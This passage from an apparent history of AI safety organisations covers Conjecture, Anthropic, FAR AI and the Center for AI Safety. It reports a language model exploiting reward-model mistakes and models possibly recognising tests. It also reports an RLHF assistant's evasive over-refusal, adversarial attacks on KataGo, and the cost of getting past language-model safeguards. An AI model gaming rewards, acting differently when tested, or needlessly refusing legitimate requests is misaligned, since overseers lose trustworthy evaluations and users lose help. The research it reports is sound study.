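Conjecture's leaders saw a draft of the critique and called it a "hit piece". They agreed that their research output had been weak, which they had already said in public, but refused to answer point by point. They said the critique attacked strategies they had abandoned and described private conversations too vaguely for anyone to respond to the details. They also believed that most of it drew on leaked confidential discussions from August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who made grants on its behalf.

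The critics replied that more than 90 percent of the critique was based on public information and on their own views, which they had formed partly by talking to Conjecture and other researchers. They said the charges of misrepresentation did not come from the confidential discussions. They removed two details that might have come from those discussions and softened the tone, but kept their conclusions.

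Conjecture attributed the quarrel to a disagreement about strategy. It accused leading figures in the San Francisco Bay Area of supporting companies that were openly trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It thought that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4 and that ARC's tests had helped make the release look safe. It argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on superintelligence instead of criticizing a small company in London. The critics shared some of these concerns but replied that other companies' faults did not excuse Conjecture's.

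The commenter who had defended risky research also thought the critics were too confident, given that they were outsiders. He doubted they could know what Conjecture's investors wanted, and said that telling people not to work somewhere required very strong evidence. After a long exchange, he partly changed his mind and agreed that advice against joining an organization should not need more evidence than advice to join one.

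Any reader can check the charges about published research, hiring and the GPT-2 project, so the critics' anonymity matters little there. The claims about investors and officials remain allegations because the critics and their sources were both unnamed, Conjecture could not contest particular meetings, and nobody has since made the evidence public.

### How the company ended

In December 2024 Conjecture published a new roadmap that described its approach as "cognitive software". In March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, on his personal blog, that the project was ending and that he was leaving to join ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already advised. ControlAI now lists him as its US executive director. It is unclear whether Conjecture still exists as a legal entity. Its undated company history still describes an active team.

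Investors gave Conjecture a fast start, but it did not become the competitor in the AI race that its critics had feared, and it remained far smaller than the billion-dollar research organization Leahy had described in 2022. Its known products never supported alignment research on that scale, and it changed its main research direction before its best result had proved useful.

ControlAI pursues the other half of Conjecture's programme, its opposition to superintelligence. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at Conjecture, and ControlAI's *About Us* lists Shimi as a policy researcher. In 2024 Miotti and Shimi wrote *The Compendium* with Leahy, Alfour and Chris Scammell, a long argument about the dangers of the race to build advanced AI. ControlAI drafts legislation, runs publicity campaigns and lobbies politicians to prohibit the development of superintelligence.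 More than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign, according to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, and ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025.

Leahy founded Conjecture to find a technical way to make superintelligent AI safe. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had yet solved alignment, and he now works to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban it, which ControlAI welcomed as the first of its kind in the United States.

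## Anthropic, a safety company that trains its own large models

Like Conjecture, Anthropic paid for alignment research with investors' money. But it raised $704 million in roughly its first sixteen months, about seventy times what Conjecture raised in 2022, and became a leading developer of the technology it hoped to make safe.

Dario Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, OpenAI's former vice president of safety and policy, and others leaving OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine former OpenAI employees besides the two Amodeis. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, interpretability, learning from human feedback, and scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more computation and data.

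### The case for building large models

Askell, Bai and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of Anthropic's thesis in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that most earlier alignment research dealt with specialized systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative. They thought that anyone who can work on a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that large language models had made direct work on alignment possible.

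Askell and colleagues shared the fear that extremely capable systems will be qualitatively different from current ones, but they thought researchers should first align the models they had, then study how the methods change as models grow. If that kept failing, researchers would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for more caution.

Anthropic also argued that some problems appear only in large models. When it announced its second funding round, it said its finding that large models' performance can change suddenly showed the need to study safety at scale.

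Training such models is expensive. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also invested. Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". On 29 April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff, SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported a second round of $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX failed that November, led the round.

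Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns but does not specify how much weight to give each. RTInsights' *$580M to Anyone Who Can Understand What Happens Inside Our Favorite AIs?* overstated what this status guarantees when it took it to mean that Anthropic was not focused on profitability. In 2023 Anthropic added a stronger safeguard, a trust whose members own no shares in the company and choose a growing part of its board.

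### Training a helpful and harmless assistant

For their 2021 experiments, Askell and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In their simplest method, which needed no further training, they wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before each user's question.

None of the example conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They seemed to pick up the assistant's character from the examples, much as janus later described in *Simulators*. The prompt made small models worse at programming but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it.

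The researchers expected prompts to have serious limits. A model that merely imitates an honest assistant might imply that it can book a flight, because an assistant in its training data could. They also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to score better answers above worse ones. Scoring worked much better when quality varied by degrees, as with summaries, but little better than imitation when answers were either right or wrong, as with programs that must pass tests.

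Anthropic next applied RLHF, which depends on such scores. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid people to talk with a model and choose between two answers at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the model on new comparisons roughly once a week.

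RLHF reduced the general abilities of small models but improved the two largest on nearly every test. Workers preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real tasks.

The researchers also measured how training can go wrong. Let π₀ be the model before RLHF and π the model after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π‖π₀) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. For much of the training, they found that

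gain in reward ≈ k × √D(π‖π₀),

where k is a constant, so doubling the gain took about four times as much drift. To find out whether the gains were real, they split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to please the first reward model and had the second one score it too. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting the first one's mistakes.

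Some of the mistakes concerned honesty. In one test the researchers wrote two answers to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted ignorance, and the other confidently gave the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538. The reward models scored the second much higher. They had learned from workers who did little checking and had often preferred answers with broken web links. This is a mild form of the problem ARC had described that winter, in which a model learns to say what its judges will believe.

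These two papers are Anthropic's best early evidence that model size matters in alignment research. Bai and colleagues remarked that someone who studied only small models could wrongly conclude that alignment training weakens all models. But the effect had already reversed at 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic's largest model was less than a third the size of GPT-3. Researchers therefore needed fairly large models they could train themselves, but not necessarily the largest in existence.

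### Reading small models

Anthropic's first interpretability research on language models needed only small models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models with at most two layers, made only of attention heads.

They showed that a one-layer model works largely like a huge table of three-word patterns, such as "keep … in mind". For an earlier word a, the current word b and a possible next word c, each head's effect is roughly

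f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c),

where f₁ is how strongly b attends to a, and f₂ is how much a then raises the probability of c. Because b and c never appear in the same factor, a head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many mistakes of this kind, which would be hard to understand from the model's output alone.

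In the one-layer model Anthropic examined, 10 of the 12 attention heads mostly copied earlier words. Two-layer models also contained induction heads, which Redwood later used to test causal scrubbing. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied these heads further in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022).

Even the one-layer model was too large for a person to grasp, since the table for one head had about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues had also left out the layers that process each word separately, because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness. People outside Anthropic could do this sort of research on small open models, as Redwood soon did with GPT-2 small.

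### Constitutional AI

The RLHF assistant was often evasive. Workers had rewarded it for avoiding harmful questions, and after one such question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by replacing people's judgements of harm with those of a model, guided by 16 written principles.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to criticize its answer according to a principle, and it noted the invasion of privacy. Told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times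 for each prompt with randomly chosen principles, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was better according to a principle. Under one principle, the judge picked the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 70 percent, the researchers used 0.7 as the label instead of rounding it to 1, which worked much better. They trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

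Workers judged the new models less harmful than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness, and the new models were almost never evasive. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because the researchers had told these workers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The workers whose judgments trained the RLHF models had not been given that instruction. Too much training also made the new models preachy. One answered a question about white supremacy by condemning the idea and then telling the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

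Some findings cast doubt on how the method worked. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference. Using more principles did not make the rewritten answers less harmful, though the researchers thought it made them more varied.

Still, anyone can read and understand a list of 16 principles, which no one can do with tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI judges could eventually supervise systems too capable for people to check. They acknowledged that this requires the judge to keep up with the system it supervises and to remain aligned itself, but their experiments tested neither condition.

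### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

The RLHF research also illustrates the main objection to Anthropic. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be easier to use and sell. That gives companies a reason to align their models, but it also makes AI more profitable, and Christiano had feared that alignment research might hasten dangerous systems in this way. A company that sells frontier models adds to this risk by pushing rivals to release theirs sooner and drawing more investment into the field.

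Anthropic at first appeared cautious about releasing its models. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version beat competitors on most common tests. The essayist Gwern Branwen then said he had come away from an October 2022 conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and let competitors move first. Moskovitz, the early investor, said he had understood something similar.

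Neither man produced a written promise, and Anthropic had already said in its first funding announcement that it meant to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them. But since both had the same impression, Amodei probably described such a policy at the time, at least as an intention.

Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that other companies would build powerful AI without it, so the important question is how they build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its practices help it recruit staff, which pushes competitors to match them. When a recruit accepts a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become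 much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but his evidence is mostly his own experience, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published scaling policies after Anthropic published the first in September 2023, but METR had been pressing companies to publish them, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 response to an earlier essay by Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused him of affirming a commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

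### From a promise to stop to a call to slow down

Anthropic's most concrete reply to such critics was its 2023 responsible scaling policy, in which it set levels of protection and promised to pause if protections fell behind. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter third level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the Race to the Top, since a company that pauses alone loses influence over those that continue. It also removes the protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

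The new policy relies on published goals and periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The company set this goal in February and declared it met in October, ahead of schedule. It can change its goals but archives the old versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but lists as a limitation that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

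In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the policy, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was worried by AI systems' growing role in building their successors and by OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for others.

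Critics doubted that the company would slow down. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* listed complaints by Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, including the weaker scaling policy, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by citing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz agreed that these were sacrifices but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

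On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was at least six weeks, that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, the company had listed its shares on Nasdaq and released two new frontier models earlier that month. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic paused alone, although its scaling policy no longer commits it to do so in a close race.

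## FAR AI, a nonprofit built to run several research agendas

FAR AI's founders wanted to support several research agendas at once and expand whichever ones worked, whereas Redwood and Conjecture each put most of their researchers on one or two ideas at a time and dropped those that produced disappointing results.

FAR AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, which Gleave (2022) and his colleagues announced on 6 July 2022 in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)*. The post names four leaders: Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University; Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons, doctoral students at Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia. It does not mention Karl Berzins, whom FAR AI now lists as a co-founder with Gleave and who was its chief operating officer by late 2023. Open Philanthropy had first supported Perez's part of the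 work in October 2021, before the launch, and Good Ventures, a partner foundation, lists a grant to Perez under an even earlier name, the Language Model Safety Fund.

### A technical team for hire

The founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to recruit them. Many capable people also wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. Gleave saw that large teams were pursuing a few agendas, mainly RLHF and interpretability, while many others had one to three people each. He thought some of these smaller agendas could grow if somebody supplied engineers and managers, which companies had little reason to do and a doctoral student could not do.

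The new fund therefore offered "a technical team as a service". It hired, trained and managed research engineers and writers, and lent them to researchers for free. An older nonprofit, BERI, already handled operations for university labs, but mostly hired people the labs had chosen. The fund planned to use its own judgement to pick agendas if demand exceeded what its staff could handle.

A job notice from that July, *Operations Manager* (2022), lists four core partners and the equivalent of six full-time staff. The partners were the fund's own four leaders, though it was also trying out work with the labs of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. At first, the fund was therefore closer to a shared staff for four young researchers than to a service for the whole field.

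### An adversary for KataGo

FAR AI's first major result grew out of Gleave's doctoral research, which had shown that a badly playing opponent could beat simulated humanoid robots by confusing them. Those robots were worse than people at their tasks, so they may have lost only because they were not very capable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

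In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo's neural network suggests likely moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses this output to explore continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it faced an opponent trying to beat it in every game, and one might expect this to have removed its weaknesses.

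Wang and colleagues trained a new network, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

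The first adversary faced a version of KataGo that played without search, and tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program and got an adversary with a different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually gives itself more than a 99 percent chance of winning for most of the game, and often notices the danger one move before the capture. This adversary took about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. It also beat the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

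| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3 percent |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82 percent |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72 percent |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting this one weakness in KataGo.

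Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned the strategy well enough to use it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy to beat several other leading programs.

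### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had trained on such positions for much longer. A new adversary still won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

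For their second defence, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker but lost 42 percent of games to the last one, again at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The training made attacks harder but did not make the program safe. People find the rings from successive rounds nearly identical and equally easy to defend against, but each new version could fool the defender.

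The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of its games against an adversary that used another version of the ring.

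Neither study tested a language model. The argument for applying their results more widely is that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the program is far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the program trains against an opponent in every game. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. Their results refute the idea that a system far better than people on average must also be reliable in the worst case.

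The Go results are a much weaker guide to how easily someone could fool a particular language model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect the vulnerability comes from self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that shares its blind spots, whereas language models learn first from human text. The adversaries could also play an unchanging target as often as they liked, while a company can watch for attacks and update its model. KataGo lost because it misjudged the board, and Redwood's injury classifier also failed by making mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about a system that understands what people want and pursues something else.

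### When larger models do worse

Perez's agenda concerned language models. Larger models predict text better, and this usually makes them better at other tasks. But they may do worse where the likely continuation is wrong. For example, larger models had repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones. In 2022 Perez and his colleagues offered prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling.

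The contest drew 99 submissions (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The researchers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants could not use, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of one company's models. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000, but none met the criteria for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. The researchers suggested four causes of inverse scaling.

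| Suspected cause | Example | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the instruction | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | Writing "fonder" |
| The model imitates human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answering no |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle not a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Choosing "dog" |
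| Examples in the prompt mislead | Judge whether a bet was worth making, after examples in which all the good bets won | Judging the bet by its result |

The third cause implies that some of these trends should reverse. Suppose a model facing two choices does the real task with probability t, does the easier one and so gets the answer wrong with probability d, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is

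t + (1 − t − d) / 2.

In an example with invented numbers, a small model that can do neither task scores 50 percent. A medium model with d = 0.8 and t = 0 scores 10 percent, and a large one with d = 0.05 and t = 0.9 scores 92.5 percent. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that larger models perform worse.

Google researchers soon found this pattern. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. With one solved example in the prompt, those four trends also turned upwards or levelled off.

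Models could still do poorly on a task after its trend reversed. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the argument about pets, but on the altered quotations it scored below chance and lower than every GPT-3 model. One trend reversed for the worse: as models grew, they first got better at copying a sentence that contained an instruction, then began to obey the instruction instead.

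The contest therefore gave little support to the fear that larger models steadily become worse at many simple tasks. It gave better evidence that results from small models can be misleading about large ones, as Anthropic had also found when RLHF weakened its small models and improved its large ones. Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of scale. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a preprint, identifies 115 problems, between 4 and 11 percent of each benchmark, on which larger open models did worse than smaller ones. It reports a very large effect on these problems, but part of the effect may come from selecting problems that larger models failed.

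### Teaching preferences from the start

RLHF corrects a model's behaviour only after pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether it would be better to teach a model what people want during pretraining. Perez was the senior author, and Tomasz Korbak was affiliated with FAR AI and two universities.

The researchers compared five methods on three goals: avoiding offensive text, not revealing personal information, and writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. The best method overall was conditional training, in which a program scores every sentence or line of the training text and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from both kinds, so it loses no information. When people use the model, they start it with the "good" marker, and it continues with the kind of text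 that followed that marker in training.

Conditional training reduced the average score for offensive text from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage is offensive. Conditional training worked much better when the researchers used it from the start than when they added it near the end, after the model had already learned to imitate offensive text. Conditionally trained models did about as well as ordinary ones on other tests.

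These models were small, with 124 million parameters. The researchers also used the same automatic scorers for training and for the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit a scorer's mistakes would have looked better than it was. All three goals could be checked by a program, unlike the cases that worried ARC. Still, scoring the text takes little computation compared with pretraining. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes that later work got good results on offensive text by marking only a fraction of the training data.

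### From incubator to security research

By December 2023, FAR AI did most of its research itself. Its year-end review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), counts 13 papers and about 12 staff. According to the review, FAR AI ran several agendas because it wanted to pursue work that was too large for individual researchers and did not suit companies' interests, and because it preferred a varied portfolio to a bet on one direction. It planned to expand the most promising projects.

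The Go work fits this plan well, because FAR AI took an idea from one student's doctorate and gave it a team and thousands of days of processor time. The language-model projects are harder to credit to FAR AI, because their authors came from many institutions and Perez was also working at Anthropic by the time the papers appeared. Only five technical staff covered robustness, learning from human feedback and the evaluation of models, so each area depended heavily on outside collaborators. But this breadth meant that FAR AI, unlike Redwood and Conjecture, could drop a project without having to find a new purpose.

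FAR AI also began to support researchers in ways that needed less of its engineers' time. In March 2023 it opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley that had about 40 members by the end of the year. It also helped organize the first International Dialogue on AI Safety that year, where Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement. In New Orleans, it held a workshop that year for 140 machine learning researchers.

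In January 2026, FAR AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments and planned to expand. It intended to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold three large workshops a year instead of two. It also aimed for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, but did not say what would count as one.

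FAR AI now calls itself a nonprofit for AI security research and adoption. It still explores new ideas and makes grants to outside researchers, but it also tests models before release and advises companies and governments on using effective safeguards. This focus is narrower than the original plan, though it follows from the founders' intention to expand whatever succeeded. Robustness, one of several topics in the 2022 launch post, is now the centre of its work.

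Its most visible product is a ranking of the safeguards that stop people from using language models to do serious harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) compares four models by the estimated cost of finding a reliable way past them. To count as reliable, a method must work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or computer security. FAR AI found no reliable method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The estimated cost was below $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. Tseng and colleagues had similarly measured a Go program's robustness by how much computation an attacker needed to beat it.

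FAR AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards at the same time. It lists the kinds of attack a frontier model should withstand. Some developer already defends against each of them in a working product, so a company that falls short cannot argue that the problem is unsolved.

The ranking gives direct evidence about language models, which the Go studies could not. Models of the same generation differed more than a hundredfold, so a developer's effort on safeguards matters a great deal. FAR AI warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure, because it tested only some attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill. The dollar figures also depend on FAR AI's own tools. In addition, FAR AI offers testing and advice to the kind of company it ranks, so it may end up grading its own clients.

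## The Center for AI Safety, from research to public advocacy

While FAR AI lent engineers to people who already worked on AI safety, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted to recruit the far larger number of machine learning researchers who did not. It planned to attract them with well-defined problems, courses, prizes and free computing power.

Dan Hendrycks founded the center with Oliver Zhang in 2022, while finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. He had already created MMLU, a set of exam questions that companies use to compare language models. In *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, Scharfenberg (2023) traces his interest in safety partly to 80,000 Hours, a career programme associated with the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Hendrycks says he was never an adherent, though his main funder, Open Philanthropy, has close ties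 to the movement.

### Building a field

Before the center was founded, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argued for the center's thesis that safety work has to start early. The paper cited a military report which estimated that engineers make about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The Internet's designers left out security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Companies may also be tempted to take shortcuts when they face competition. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. If a large research community worked out safety methods in advance, companies could adopt them more cheaply and regulators could demand more.

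The researchers divided the work into four areas. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected these to a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seat belt.

| Area | Aim | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Make models withstand attacks and rare events | Vulnerability |
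| Monitoring | Detect misuse and hidden behaviour | Exposure |
| Alignment | Give models goals that reflect human values | Hazard |
| Systemic safety | Protect a model's surroundings, for example from cyberattacks | All three |

Hendrycks and Mazeika also measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Redwood's final filter, which let through an injury in an estimated 2.2 of every 100,000 sentences, would score about 4.7. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. For most products there is a point where this is good enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika saw no such point for a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

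*Unsolved Problems* said little about such a catastrophe. In a later post, Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This was sensible if the aim was to get them working on robustness, but some of them might then join the field without hearing its founders' main reason for starting it.

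*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts from 2022, stated the strategy more openly. Exploratory research with no settled methods, which would include much of ARC's theory, cannot absorb many people. Research that also makes models more capable can, but it would be dangerous for thousands of people to do it. The series therefore proposed safety research that follows the established practices of machine learning and adds little to general capability. It presented this as a complement to existing approaches.

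Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise warned that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire by increasing capability. A new training method might halve a model's harmful mistakes but also give it abilities that developers would otherwise have reached a year later. Everyone would then have a year less to prepare for those abilities. Safety research should therefore improve the balance between safety and capability.

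The center planned for philosophers to clarify vague problems and for its own researchers to turn those problems into benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The wider field would then compete to improve the scores.

### Courses, computers and prizes

An introductory course on ML safety came first. Hendrycks spent eight months preparing the material, which he, Zhang and the user TW123 presented in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, posted on 6 August 2022. Existing reading lists were mostly written for readers already open to the idea of existential risk, and none had the lectures and assignments of a university course.

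The figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), its own review of that year.

| Programme | What it offered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster, opened February 2023 | Free computing power for safety research | About 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers by November |
| Introduction to ML Safety | Two online cohorts | About 100 participants |
| Philosophy Fellowship | Seven months of research for a dozen philosophers | 21 papers |
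| Trojan Detection Competition | A contest to find hidden triggers in models and provoke harmful output | More than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions |
| Law and AI Safety workshop | Three days for 20 academics and policymakers | Some attendees founded a consortium |
| Socials at two large conferences | Informal meetings about safety | About 300 people at each |

Computing power was probably the most useful of these, because academics often cannot afford to run large models. By April 2025, the center's cluster had 256 A100 processors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. In the center's survey, 70 percent of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster, and the rest said it sped up their work considerably. People who receive free computing have reason to praise it, and the survey does not show what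 they would otherwise have worked on. But the cluster supported research that people outside the center found important, including a paper showing that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A".

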